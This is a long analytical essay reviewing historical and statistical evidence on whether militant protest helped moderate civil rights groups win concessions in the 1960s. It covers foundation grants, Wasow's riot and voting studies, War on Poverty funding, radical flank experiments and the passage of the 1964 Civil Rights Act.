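The timing of the grant, after the riot, suggests that a large donor responded to disorder, but the money went to the militants themselves. Karen Ferguson's *Top Down* (2013), a critical history of the Ford Foundation in these years, treats the foundation's interest in Black Power as an attempt to manage the movement. If she is right, fear of militants does not necessarily help moderates, because a donor who fears militants can fund them directly.

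Congress reacted to grants of this kind in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which restricted foundation grants for voter registration. Faulkenbury blames mainly two southern senators, Herman Talmadge and Russell Long. Among other restrictions, an organization that wanted such money now had to work in at least five states. The law caused permanent trouble for the Voter Education Project and undid part of what the tax ruling had granted. Critics of the foundations emphasized the Cleveland grant to CORE, so Ford's support for a militant group may have helped to damage a more moderate one. But southern senators had reason to dislike the Voter Education Project even without the Cleveland grant, because it had helped to register some 688,000 Black voters between 1962 and 1964, by Faulkenbury's count.

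### Channeling, capture or partnership

Jenkins and Eckert's *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986) found that protest came first and the money later. The Voter Education Project fits this pattern, since it opened two years after the sit-ins began. "Channeling" means that donors steer a movement they did not create toward professional organizations and more conventional methods. Kennedy hoped for this in 1961, but the SNCC and CORE grants show that it did not always work, at least while those groups had their own reasons for confrontation and could decide how to do the work.

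Megan Ming Francis (2019) makes a stronger claim in *The Price of Civil Rights*. She argues that funders use their financial leverage to change what an organization works for, which she calls movement capture. Her evidence comes from the NAACP's early decades. From 1916 the association concentrated on stopping lynching. It got a bill through the House in 1922 and won an important Supreme Court case the next year. The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, then offered it far more money than it had ever received from one donor. According to Chin, the fund at first let the NAACP set its own priorities but later insisted on education. The NAACP's director, Walter White, resisted but eventually gave way. Francis counted the subjects in the minutes of the NAACP's board and found that, after the grant, education came up more often and lynching less.

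This evidence of influence is better than any produced for the 1960s because it compares an organization's agenda before and after a grant. It also shows that funders can capture an organization without fearing radicals. The Garland Fund's directors were radicals themselves, and they thought education would help unite Black and white workers.

The Voter Education Project supplied a quarter of SNCC's budget in 1962, so SNCC is the obvious 1960s case for testing whether funders redirected a civil rights group. SNCC did shift toward voter registration, but Bob Moses and local Black leaders had wanted that before the money came, and SNCC did not give up direct action to get the funding.

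Dobson and Faulkenbury think the foundations mostly acted as partners, strengthening groups that were already effective. Their best-known witnesses are not neutral. Dunbar, who said that Field and Taconic had left him "completely alone", became head of the Field Foundation in 1965. Lewis, who denied that Currier's money came with conditions, took a job at Field the following year. The Selma file and CORE's report from Louisiana are more convincing because they date from the period and show what the groups did with their grants.

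There is little direct evidence that the donors feared militants. The fear behind the Voter Education Project was mainly Robert Kennedy's, and it concerned the Freedom Rides. In August 1963 the Hartford Courant quoted a spokesman for Currier's council who promised experienced leaders who would "prevent things from getting out of hand" and keep "irresponsible elements" from violence. This is the radical flank argument, but the council was trying to raise money, so the quote is better evidence of what it thought wealthy donors wanted to hear than of why they gave. The same council had just given CORE as much as it gave the NAACP's lawyers.

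## Statistical studies of protest, riots and federal action

Statistical studies try to estimate what the government would have done without militant groups, which officials' conversations and donors' accounts cannot show. Kennedy, for example, never said which bill he would have sent to Congress without the Birmingham riot. The studies compare places or periods that had a lot of protest with similar ones that had little. If the two later differ in votes or federal money, and nothing else explains the difference, protest probably caused it.

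National totals do not allow such a comparison. The Justice Department counted more than 2,000 demonstrations in 1963, but researchers cannot observe the United States that year without them. Most researchers therefore compare the country's roughly 3,000 counties. But if a riot in Detroit had frightened Congress into spending more everywhere, quiet counties would have gained along with Detroit, and comparing counties would not reveal the riot's effect.

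Researchers can count protests and riots because newspapers reported their dates and places, but reliable local membership figures for groups such as the Nation of Islam are scarce. The studies therefore mostly test how voters and officials responded to protest and disorder, which is only part of the radical flank claim.

### Votes near protests and riots

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, asked how Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected newspapers, Congress, public opinion and presidential elections. He sorted them by what the protesters did, so a peaceful march that the police attacked still counts as nonviolent. The nonviolent events come from a database that researchers compiled from the New York Times index. For violent events, he also used a list by the sociologist Gregg Lee Carter, which covers 1964 to 1971 and includes only events with at least 30 participants and some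 detectable injury or damage. More than 750 protests in the period turned violent.

Wasow treated a county as exposed to a protest if one took place within 100 miles during the two years before a presidential election. The protest needed at least ten participants or, in Carter's data, ten arrests. He chose the distance to match the reach of local news, since people in Philadelphia would probably have heard about a riot in Newark, 85 miles away. He followed the Democratic share of each county's vote through the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Comparing each county with itself over time removes the influence of its fixed characteristics. To isolate white voters, he ran many of the estimates only on counties at least 90 percent white.

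The Democratic vote share was about 1.6 percentage points higher in counties near nonviolent protests, and up to 2.5 points higher in some versions of the analysis. It was 2.2 to 5.4 points lower in counties near violent protests.

In the openDemocracy article *Are riots counterproductive and who decides*, the sociologist Matteo Tiratelli objected that these models have no controls for time. The Democrats' national share of the vote fell from 61 percent in 1964 to 43 percent in 1968. Peaceful civil rights protest peaked before the 1964 election, and rioting peaked before the 1968 election. A county that had marches in 1963 and a riot in 1967 could therefore show Wasow's pattern just by following the national trend.

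Wasow's separate analysis of the April 1968 riots avoids this objection because it compares counties in a single election. He had no similar test for nonviolent protest, so his evidence that peaceful marches gained votes for the Democrats is weaker than his evidence that riots lost them.

### Headlines and speeches in Congress

Few voters saw a protest in person, so Wasow also looked at how news of protests might reach them. He collected 274,950 front-page headlines, along with the Congressional Record and polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The share naming civil rights rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. The share naming crime and riots rose from single digits to 41 percent in August 1967.

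The 1963 jump is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Gaby's view that public opinion changed too little in the first half of that year to explain Kennedy's bill. They could still be right if most of the jump came after he announced the bill on June 11, or if people thought the issue important without wanting a new law.

Wasow then used a Granger test to check whether protest came before the news and speeches or after them. The test measures whether a forecast of today's headlines based on yesterday's headlines improves when yesterday's protests are added. Nonviolent protest helped to predict headlines, speeches in Congress and public concern about civil rights. Violent protest helped to predict headlines and speeches about riots, but not public concern about them. Speeches and news coverage in turn helped to predict the other trends.

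As a check, Wasow tested whether riots predicted attention to civil rights and whether peaceful protests predicted attention to riots. He found no significant relationship in 17 of 18 tests, and the exception concerned headlines. These results bear directly on the radical flank claim, although Wasow did not design the tests for that purpose. If riots had made members of Congress more interested in what Wilkins and King were asking for, they should have talked more about civil rights and voting rights after riots, but Wasow found no sign that they did. However, his tests of speeches looked only one day ahead, so they would miss a response that took weeks, and the Congressional Record does not include private bargaining.

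Newspapers also described violent and nonviolent protests in different words. Wasow analyzed 3,213 articles about 500 randomly chosen protests, 115 of them violent. Reporters used "march" about two and a half times as often for nonviolent protests, and "shot" about three times as often for violent ones. Some of this difference is inevitable, because an article about a shooting has to mention it. The word "store" is a better example. Among articles that used it, 46 percent of those covering nonviolent protests were about stores facing boycotts, sit-ins or lunch counter protests, while 77 percent of those covering violent protests also contained the word "riot".

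Police violence increased the amount of coverage without changing its subject. Inkstick's *The Power of Protest, Part I* reports that the New York Times gave almost three times as much coverage to a protest where both sides used violence as to one where neither did. When the police attacked peaceful marchers, though, reporters still wrote mainly about rights. This supports the rival explanation that the extremists who helped the movement were white segregationists. In Wasow's data, a sheriff's violence could bring the marchers more favorable attention than a riot would have.

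### Rain in April 1968

After King's murder on April 4, 1968, riots broke out in some cities but not others. Carter lists 137 violent protests that month. Wasow found that the Democratic vote share that November was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower in counties near one of these protests than in comparable counties farther away. But counties near riots may have differed in ways he could not measure, such as how frightened white residents already were.

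To get around this, Wasow used rainfall. People are less likely to gather in the street when it rains, and rainfall doesn't depend on local politics. Differences in rainfall can therefore stand in for an experiment in which riots happen in randomly chosen places. Statisticians call rainfall used this way an instrumental variable.

Suppose, for example, that counties with dry weather that week were 20 percentage points more likely to be near a riot than wet counties, and that the Democrats did 1 point worse in the dry counties. Only one in five dry counties would then have been near a riot because of the weather. The Democrats must have lost about 5 points in those counties to lose an average of 1 point across all the dry ones.

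Wasow estimated a Democratic loss of 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90 percent white. He also checked rainfall in the days before King's murder and from April 11 to April 30, when there were few riots. Rainfall in neither period predicted the November vote, though it should have if rainy counties had simply been more Democratic.

The method requires that rain that week affected the vote only through riots. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, argues that studies of this kind rarely meet the condition. Researchers have used weather to stand in for so many different things that their own results suggest other ways it could affect outcomes, and Mellon lists 194 possible violations. Direct effects of a plausible size would often overturn the published findings. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science* (2023), which replicated more than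 60 studies, similarly warns that it is easier to argue that weather is random than that it has only one effect.

If dry weather in the invented example cost the Democrats 0.6 points for some reason unrelated to riots, then riots explain only 0.4 points of the gap, and the estimate falls from 5 points to 2. One possible reason is that weather systems cover whole regions, so the wet and dry counties of one week in April lay in different parts of the country, and some parts may have been moving toward the Republicans faster than others. Wasow's checks make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the rain fell in different places in the other weeks.

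| Comparison | Democratic vote share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Near nonviolent protests, 1964–1972 | 1.6 to 2.5 points higher | No control for national swings between elections |
| Near violent protests, 1964–1972 | 2.2 to 5.4 points lower | No control for national swings between elections |
| Near the April 1968 riots | 1.6 to 1.8 points lower | Counties near riots may have differed in other ways |
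| Near the April 1968 riots, using rainfall | 5.6 to 7.9 points lower | Rain may have affected votes by another route |

All three estimates for riots are negative, and they have different weaknesses, so the riots probably reduced the Democratic vote. The size of the loss is much less certain. The rainfall estimate is at least three times as large as the one from direct comparison. This may be because it measures the effect only in places where the weather determined whether a riot happened, or because rainfall was related to the vote for some other reason.

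### The 1968 election without the riots

Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, lost the 1968 election to the Republican Richard Nixon by about half a million votes. To test whether Humphrey would have won without the April riots, Wasow used his estimates to simulate the election 10,000 times. In each simulation, he moved about 1.96 percent of the vote from Nixon to Humphrey in every county near a riot, with a little random variation, and recalculated the result. The 1.96 figure is the average of two of his smaller estimates, so he did not rely on the rainfall result.

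Humphrey won 7,519 of the simulated elections, or about 75 percent. In the most common outcome he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio and finished with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed. Wasow assumed that the riots reduced Humphrey's vote share by about two percentage points, so the 75 percent is how often a loss of about that size decided the election, not the probability that the riots elected Nixon. The figure would be lower if the true loss was one point.

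Wasow's scenario also requires that King was not killed, since his murder set off the riots. King would then have continued to criticize the Vietnam War and organize poor people through the summer of 1968, and no estimate of the riots' effect accounts for how that would have affected Humphrey's campaign.

Wasow's critics have mostly attacked his framing. Nathan Robinson (2020), in *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research*, accepts the numbers but rejects using whether Humphrey won as a test of whether protest succeeded. By 1968 Humphrey was defending the Vietnam War, and he had been photographed arm in arm with Lester Maddox, Georgia's segregationist governor. After the Democratic convention, his campaign had no money and trailed by 15 points in the polls. Robinson argues that singling out rioters as the cause of Humphrey's defeat shifts attention from people with far more power.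 The rioters also did not deliberately choose rioting as a tactic. Edward Vaughn, a Black Power activist in Detroit, remembered feeling that the 1967 riot had "paid off" because white people were finally listening.

Wasow answered that Robinson had made factual errors, misstated King's beliefs and rejected findings because they were politically unwelcome. Robinson conceded that he had dismissed the research too casually. Rojas, in *Why Violence Does Not Work for Social Movements*, notes that Wasow also rebutted at length the charge that his work lets people blame rioters and ignore other causes.

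Robinson's point about Humphrey limits what the study can show about concessions, whoever is right about blame. The Democratic vote in November 1968 is a poor measure of what officials gave the NAACP. Congress had passed the ban on housing discrimination seven months earlier, days after the riots that Wasow thinks lost Humphrey the election.

### War on Poverty grants in the South

Federal grants are closer to concessions than votes are, and there are good records of those made under the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964. The act created the Office of Economic Opportunity, which could pay local organizations without going through a governor or mayor. From 1965 to 1968 its Community Action Program distributed $2.64 billion in 1968 dollars. A formula set most of each state's share, but the agency could choose where to spend the money within a state, so where it went is evidence of what federal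 officials were responding to.

Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* reported that counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50 percent more War on Poverty funding than counties without one, and that funding rose with the level of activity. The figure comes from Banerjee, Young and Schwartz's *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, which covers all 736 counties of eight southern states from 1965 to 1968. They found that the program was most extensive where Black protest was strongest. Disrupting white-owned businesses and putting pressure on government were both effective ways to get funding. Elections and officials' own judgments of need had little effect where there was no organized movement.

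Protest may not explain all of the 50 percent gap, because counties with movements may also have had more Black colleges, larger towns and more groups able to run a program. The grants depended on local applications, which were few at first. Bailey and Duquette (2014), in *How Johnson Fought the War on Poverty*, calculate that Mississippi received about 3 percent of its formula allocation in the program's first fiscal year. Most states caught up as local organizations sent in more applications. A county where SNCC or the NAACP had worked for years had people who could complete the forms, whether or not federal officials feared them.

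Other research also suggests that organization mattered. Andrews found that Mississippi counties whose movement organizations had strong structures, resources and leadership obtained more Community Action money between 1965 and 1971. *Black Power, White Resistance, and Public Policy*, a study of grants in the same state in 1968 and 1972, found that electoral tactics worked when the people running a program were sympathetic. Andrews and Gaby conclude from the wider literature that the evidence linking policy change to movement organizations is stronger than the evidence linking it to protest.

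Pressure from Congress could also defeat officials who wanted to help. The Child Development Group won a federal grant for preschools in rural Mississippi, and its work offered a model for desegregating the state's public schools. Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, who controlled appropriations, threatened to hold up Johnson's other legislation, including money for Vietnam. The administration gave way and cut the group's funding.

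These studies provide little evidence on whether militants helped moderates, because they generally count the movement as a whole. A newer study, Williams's *The Movement Never Came Here* (2024), separates the organizations, comparing southern counties by whether CORE, SNCC, the NAACP or SCLC had been active in them. Racial inequality fell further in counties where certain of these groups had been present, and equality in education improved in counties with CORE or SNCC, which counts in favor of the more militant organizations. But the study measured outcomes for Black residents and gives no evidence that officials turned to the NAACP out of fear of SNCC. The counties that improved in education were also more urban and had Black colleges, which could have attracted the activists.

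### Riots and public spending

Bailey and Duquette found that riots "played little role" in where federal grants went. They tested nationwide whether counties with more severe riots received more money, as would be expected if officials were using grants to prevent unrest. Because of the result, they dropped their discussion of this test from the published article. Poverty and the nonwhite share of the population mattered more, and together accounted for about 30 percent of the variation that the model could explain. Political rewards for loyal or closely contested districts explained less than 1 percent of the total variation.

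Despite the apparent contradiction, this result may be compatible with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that need mattered little without a movement. Bailey and Duquette's results were much weaker for the South than for the rest of the country. In the South, poverty explained less than 1 percent of the variation, and all their factors combined explained less than 3 percent. Protest, which they did not measure, could explain much of the rest. Together, the two studies suggest that antipoverty money followed organized protest in the South but did not follow riots nationally, which weakens the case that fear of violence moved officials.

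Riots may still have increased total appropriations under the act, which grew from $237 million in fiscal year 1965 to $867 million in 1968, as the riots were getting worse. The program was new in 1965 and would have grown anyway, and comparing counties cannot show whether Congress would have approved less in calmer years.

Research on welfare payments goes back further. In 1971 the social scientists Richard Cloward and Frances Fox Piven argued that governments expand relief to buy off unrest. According to Wasow's review, later studies reached contradictory results. In 1997 Richard Fording found that violence by Black Americans increased spending on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash program for poor families, but only under specific conditions. Other researchers found no effect or identified serious flaws in the earlier methods. Other studies, including James Button's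 in 1978, found that governments also responded with force, and several of these link disorder to higher police spending.

Even a clear rise in welfare payments would be uncertain evidence of a radical flank effect, because the payments went to poor families, while the NAACP and the Urban League were mainly asking for jobs, schools and fair housing. Affirmative action, or policies that actively favor the hiring of Black workers, is a better candidate because it was much closer to what these organizations wanted. The sociologist John Skrentny found that the sense of crisis after the riots helped persuade political and business leaders to support it.

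The amount of violence may also matter. Wasow acknowledges that a few violent protests might have had a different effect from the hundreds he studied. McCoy (2019) uses twentieth-century American cases to argue that riots tend to get rioters what they want when the riots are spontaneous and damage only property. By that rule, the Watts and Detroit riots should have failed, since dozens of people died in each.

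### How spending can rise while votes are lost

An administration can grant more after a riot and also lose support over it, because officials and voters respond at different times and for different reasons. An administrator who wants to restore calm can approve a grant within weeks. A white voter in Ohio who sees the riot on television gets nothing from that grant and has to wait until November to vote. The grants also benefit a limited number of places, while anger can spread wherever the riot is reported.

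Bailey and Duquette found something similar in elections to the House of Representatives. The Democrats gained in the poorest counties, and a poverty rate 16 points higher was associated with a Democratic share 1.8 points higher in 1966. But a nonwhite population share 16 points higher was associated with a Democratic share 1.4 points lower in 1968, even though turnout had risen. This fall occurred in the South. Bailey and Duquette suggest either a backlash or disappointment with the antipoverty program. Backlash seems more likely, because 85 percent of nonwhite voters nationally still chose the Democrats for president that year, according to polls that Wasow cites. The county figures cannot settle the question because they do not show how individuals voted.

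Lost votes can then undo the concessions. In 1967 Congress began giving local governments control over parts of the antipoverty program. Nixon moved more of it to other agencies, and the Office of Economic Opportunity eventually closed. Summing up the research, Rojas says violent protest may win attention and some policy response, but "at great cost".

Voters do not always turn against the rioters' side. The political scientist Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that some Los Angeles voters became more liberal on ballot measures about education after the city's 1992 riot. Enos told Daniela Blei that people should be careful about applying Wasow's findings to the present, because the destruction was far greater in the 1960s and racial attitudes have changed since then.

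### Survey experiments and the Just Stop Oil poll

Recent experiments can isolate the effect of a radical group much better than any study of the 1960s can, because the researchers decide which participants read about the group. But the experiments measure only public support for moderates, not whether officials make concessions.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found a small gain for a moderate group when another group used radical tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics, which included blocking traffic, damaging property and using inflammatory language, made people identify less with the movement and support its cause less. The two results are compatible if people think worse of the group that uses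 such tactics and better of the one that doesn't. They conflict only when the public sees the whole movement as one group, as many white Americans did in the 1960s.

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a violent wing had different effects in two similar experiments. Participants read a made-up newspaper article about a movement that was entirely nonviolent, entirely violent, or mostly peaceful with a violent wing. In the first experiment, 485 people read about protests against a British university's cuts to sustainable catering. The violent wing made them more willing to join or give money to the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking in the United States, and the violent wing reduced support for the radicals instead. People who already sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics in the second experiment.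 Because the experiments differed in country, cause and sample, it is impossible to say which difference changed the result.

The research group Social Change Lab studied a real campaign, in which activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterward. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The rise was larger among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more.

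This is the radical flank effect outside a laboratory, but an international climate conference held at the same time might also explain the result, since people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the conference and Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab replies that the conference should then have made the same people more supportive of climate policies, and it did not. The survey may also have increased the contrast between the two groups by asking about them together.

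Support for climate policies rose during the fortnight, but people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil did not account for the rise. Their support grew slightly less than other people's, though the difference was small enough to be chance. There were also signs that the campaign further alienated people who already disliked environmental groups. Just Stop Oil seems to have won some new sympathizers for Friends of the Earth, but not for the policies a government would have had to adopt.

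## Why the federal government could concede, and how private businesses differed

A movement can win public sympathy and still get no concessions, because these depend partly on what decision-makers stand to lose and what they have the power to give. In the spring of 1963, the civil rights movement won concessions from both the merchants of Birmingham and the federal government, but only the federal government had to worry about elections.

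### Votes in the North and the South

A president wins office state by state, so a group of voters in a closely divided state can have influence far out of proportion to its size. Many Black families had moved from the South, where officials kept most Black people from voting, to northern cities where they could vote. Neither party could count on their votes. Two out of five Black voters had chosen the Republican ticket in 1956, Filvaroff and Wolfinger note, and both parties wrote their strongest civil rights platforms yet for the 1960 election. Kennedy won 75 percent of the Black vote, helped by a well-publicized telephone call he made after a Georgia judge jailed King.

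Kennedy carried Illinois by fewer than 9,000 votes. If the Republicans had kept their 1956 share of the Black vote there, they would have gained 15 of every 100 Black voters and Kennedy would have lost the same 15, a swing of 30 votes in the margin. At that rate, 30,000 Black voters could have cost him the state, and Chicago alone had many more. (This assumes that Black voters in Illinois moved in step with those in the rest of the country.)

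White southern Democrats pushed Kennedy in the opposite direction. In 1963 some of Louisiana's leading segregationists wanted to replace the party's presidential electors with independents who could withhold the state's electoral votes from him. On June 3 Kennedy telephoned the governor, Jimmie Davis, to ask for help in stopping the plan. He called again to thank Davis on June 14, three days after announcing his civil rights bill. As Germany describes it, Kennedy needed a big turnout of Black and white liberals outside the South without alienating too many white Democrats inside it.

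Northern Black voters had helped elect Kennedy in 1960 and got little from him for two years, so their votes alone cannot explain the civil rights bill. When the White House debated the bill after Birmingham, opponents warned that southern Democrats would retaliate against his tax and farm bills. Supporters did not want Republicans to take the lead on civil rights, but the argument that won was that voters would hold the president responsible if protests kept spreading, and that running for reelection amid that much disorder would be as bad as running in a depression. Kennedy could therefore expect to lose votes over the bill and still think he would lose more by doing nothing.

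Fear of disorder did not have to lead to a civil rights bill. Filvaroff and Wolfinger think Kennedy might have succeeded with a respectable appeal for calm, in which he deplored police brutality, acknowledged the marchers' grievances and told them to rely on the courts. Many Americans would have welcomed such an appeal.

### What Washington could order, and what it could pay for

Federal officials could overrule a governor by force. In 1962, Kennedy sent the army to the University of Mississippi when a mob attacked about 300 marshals in a riot that killed two people. Soldiers could protect one student on one campus, but there were thousands of segregated lunch counters, too many to desegregate by force.

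Courts could reach more places, but slowly. Ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, only 2 percent of Black students in the South attended school with white students. In March 1963 Kennedy and Nicholas Katzenbach, then the deputy attorney general, discussed the trouble that judges Kennedy himself had appointed in Louisiana and Mississippi were causing in desegregation cases.

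A ban on segregation in private businesses needed a legal basis that the Supreme Court would accept. Congress had passed such a ban in 1875, but the court struck it down in 1883, ruling that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection gave Congress no authority over private firms. Cook, Jones and colleagues explain in *The Evolution of Access to Public Accommodations in the United States* that the 1964 act relied instead on Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states. The act therefore covered hotels, restaurants and theaters that took part in interstate commerce. An Atlanta motel sued at once, and the court upheld the law that December. According to the National Park Service, owners had claimed a right to serve whomever they chose, but this claim had little force after the ruling.

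Federal funding gave the government more power to end segregation than the administration expected. Title VI of the civil rights bill banned discrimination in programs that received federal funds. Kennedy's officials had included it partly so that Representative Adam Clayton Powell would no longer propose bans on segregation as amendments to other liberal bills. Many Republicans would vote for such an amendment and then against the amended bill, which moderate Southerners could no longer support either. The officials thought they might later trade Title VI away. Southern members of Congress, who had used their seniority to bring federal grants home, saw its importance sooner. After the education act of 1965 gave billions of dollars to local schools, the government used Title VI to end legal segregation in them.

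### Demands that a statute could meet

Congress could meet the protesters' main demand in 1963 by requiring restaurants to serve Black customers, and anyone could check whether a restaurant was obeying by sitting down and ordering. Jobs and income were harder to provide by law. In a memorandum that Andrews and Gaby quote, Louis Oberdorfer, the assistant attorney general who had supplied arguments for the bill, later wrote to Robert Kennedy that desegregating restaurants "will do a penniless Negro little good".

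Many northern members of Congress also believed that the law would change little for their own constituents. Some northern states and cities already had similar laws, and southern legislators complained, accurately, that the bill was aimed at them. The northern members were partly wrong about their region. Cook and colleagues studied the *Green Book*, a travel guide published from 1936 to 1966 that listed businesses willing to serve Black travelers. Most of its listings were outside the South, which suggests that Black travelers could not count on service outside the South either. The belief still made it easier for northern members to vote yes, but they could not believe the same about the 1966 housing bill.

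### Reputation abroad

Birmingham made the United States look antidemocratic to many people around the world, as Kent Germany writes. But the Cold War was just as intense in 1961 and 1962, when Kennedy proposed very little, so embarrassment abroad can explain the bill only if the pictures from Birmingham made it much worse. Filvaroff and Wolfinger do not mention this embarrassment in their account of the White House argument over the bill. It probably made officials more willing to act, but the evidence that it decided anything is weaker than the evidence about votes and disorder.

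### The president could propose but not grant

Kennedy could not give the movement a civil rights law, because only Congress could pass one. Southerners controlled many key committees through seniority, and in his first two years Kennedy held back on civil rights partly because he needed the chairmen's support for other legislation. The administration mildly supported a voting bill in 1962, but two attempts to end the Senate filibuster each failed by 21 votes.

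Almost no southern Democrat would support the 1963 bill, so it needed about 60 Republicans in the House. Many Republicans did not see why they should rescue a Democratic president just before an election. William McCulloch of Ohio, the senior Republican on the House Judiciary Committee, thought a law was justified, although he was a conservative from a mostly white, small-town district. But he believed Senate Democrats had betrayed House Republicans in 1957 and 1960 by bargaining away civil rights provisions the Republicans had voted for. He would help only if the administration stuck to a bill that could pass both chambers.

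Katzenbach and McCulloch negotiated a version of the civil rights bill. Then liberal Democrats on a subcommittee, encouraged by civil rights lobbyists, approved the much stronger version that Kennedy opposed in October. McCulloch was furious and told the administration that it would have to cut the bill back itself and take the blame. Robert Kennedy spent several days before the committee doing so. The Chicago congressman whose vote Mayor Daley had promised was supposed to propose the first cut, but he withdrew his amendment. A Republican who opposed the whole bill then moved to approve the strong version, and most of the committee began voting for it. Liberals wanted it to pass, while Southerners expected the full House to kill it. Before the roll call ended, bells rang to announce the House session, and a supporter of the administration stopped the vote on a technicality.

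To put the agreement back together, Kennedy and McCulloch had to give the liberals more than either had wanted. The new compromise included a broad ban on job discrimination, taken from an earlier Republican bill, and a stronger Title VI. (Filvaroff and Wolfinger date the committee's approval to November 20, but Kennedy thanked the House Republican leader for it on October 29, so November 20 is probably when the committee formally sent the bill to the House.)

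This was a kind of radical flank effect inside Congress. The liberals' bill nearly destroyed the compromise but also strengthened it. The pressure came from Democratic congressmen and the NAACP's lobbying allies, though, so the episode provides little evidence about the influence of SNCC or the Nation of Islam.

In February 1964 the House passed the bill by 290 votes to 130. Only 34 Republicans voted no, so Democrats must have cast the other 96 votes against it.

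James Eastland of Mississippi, a segregationist, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and would have tried to block the bill there. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, avoided the committee by placing the House bill directly on the Senate calendar, according to the U.S. Senate's *Landmark Legislation*. Southern senators began their filibuster on March 9. They could also stop business at any time by pointing out that fewer than 51 senators were present. The bill's supporters then had to bring in 51 senators while the Southerners stayed away.

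Ending the filibuster took 67 votes. The Senate had 67 Democrats, but 20 were sure to refuse, so supporters needed at least 20 Republicans. They could find perhaps a dozen among the party's moderates and liberals. The rest had to be conservatives from plains and mountain states, where few Black people lived and unions were weak. When these senators traveled home, ministers, priests and rabbis met with them.

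Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, could persuade most of them. Civil rights lobbyists wanted to denounce him for delaying, but Hubert Humphrey, who was managing the bill, instead praised him in public and said he would do the right thing when the time came. Dirksen eventually filed more than 100 amendments. Filvaroff and Wolfinger judge that most of the changes he got were cosmetic, but numerous enough for conservative Republicans to say they had won something.

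On June 10 the Senate voted 71 to 29 for cloture, the first time it had ended a filibuster on a civil rights bill. The U.S. Senate's *Civil Rights Filibuster Ended* describes how Clair Engle of California, who could not speak because of a brain tumor, voted yes by pointing to his eye. Because 23 Democrats voted no, supporters needed 23 Republican votes, and they got 27. The Senate passed the bill nine days later, and the House accepted the Senate's version on July 2.

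Johnson's firm support mattered because Dirksen would have had less reason to settle if Johnson had offered to weaken the bill. But in 164 interviews about the bill's passage, Filvaroff and Wolfinger found almost no sign that Johnson played an active personal part. The possible exception was an offer on silver policy to a Nevada senator whose vote turned out to be unnecessary. Johnson did more through other people, and in one recorded call he urged Wilkins to lobby Dirksen.

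Protest and fear of disorder led the administration to propose the bill, but ending the filibuster depended partly on senators from states with few Black residents and little protest. These senators had much less reason to fear militants or Black voters.

### The Birmingham merchants

Birmingham's white business leaders agreed to negotiate on May 7, 1963, and reached a settlement on May 10. They promised to desegregate restaurants, restrooms and drinking fountains by midsummer and to hire more Black workers. Merchants were not elected, so Black residents could not pressure them by voting, and few Black residents could vote at all. The merchants also did not need a city council majority, which would have been hard to get. Bull Connor, the official in charge of the police, had lost the election for mayor but was refusing to leave office.

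Sidney Smyer, who had made his money in real estate, led the businessmen who wanted to settle. "I'm still a segregationist," he said that May, but "I'm not a damn fool." Five weeks of boycotts, sit-ins and marches had cost businesses millions of dollars in sales. King had concluded from his failure in Albany, Georgia, that protesters should pressure merchants, who could then pressure politicians.

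But merchants were not always free to settle. Biggs and Andrews (2015) report in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* that Albany's city commission blocked local businesses that tried to concede. Birmingham's businessmen may have found it easier to settle because nobody was firmly in control of the city.

### Disruption costs and concession costs

In *Local Struggles*, the political scientist Joseph Luders (2012) explains decisions like Smyer's by comparing the disruption cost, which is what a target loses by holding out against a protest, with the concession cost, which is what it loses by giving in. A target should concede when it expects to lose more from disruption than from conceding. Both estimates depend on what third parties might do, such as white customers who could punish a store for desegregating.

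In a hypothetical example, a protest costs a downtown store $30,000 a month in sales. If the store desegregates its lunch counter while its rivals do not, the owner expects to lose $10,000 a month in white customers' business for two years. If all the stores desegregate together, white customers have fewer places to go, and he expects to lose only $2,000 a month.

| What the owner expects | Loss from holding out | Loss from conceding | Cheaper choice |
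|---|---|---|---|
| One month of protest; all stores concede together | $30,000 | $48,000 | Hold out |
| Four months of protest; his store concedes alone | $120,000 | $240,000 | Hold out |
| Four months of protest; all stores concede together | $120,000 | $48,000 | Concede |
| Four months of protest even if all stores concede | $120,000 | $168,000 | Hold out |

The last case matters most for the radical flank claim. The owner pays the $48,000 for conceding and loses the $120,000 anyway, because the protest continues. Militants can make disruption more expensive, but he gains nothing by settling with moderates unless they can end it. In Birmingham, King was able to do this, at least for a day. He announced a victory and left town, and then the bombs and the riot endangered the settlement.

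Luders expects downtown stores, businesses that needed Black customers and branches of national chains to be much more vulnerable to protest than farms and factories. Lunch counters were especially vulnerable because they were usually inside stores that invited Black people to shop but would not let them sit down to eat. In May 1963 the Justice Department counted 204 cities with at least one desegregated lunch counter, but only 141 with a desegregated restaurant and 109 with a desegregated theater.

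Biggs and Andrews tested how much protest mattered, using data on 334 southern and border cities. Students held sit-ins in 66 of them between February 1 and mid-April 1960, before any southern city had desegregated its lunch counters. By the end of 1961, 90 had done so. After allowing for local organizations, politics and economic conditions, they found that a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 36 percent. Sit-ins in nearby cities also raised the odds. A white segregationist organization cut them by about five-sixths, as one would expect if owners feared what white customers would do to a store that gave in.

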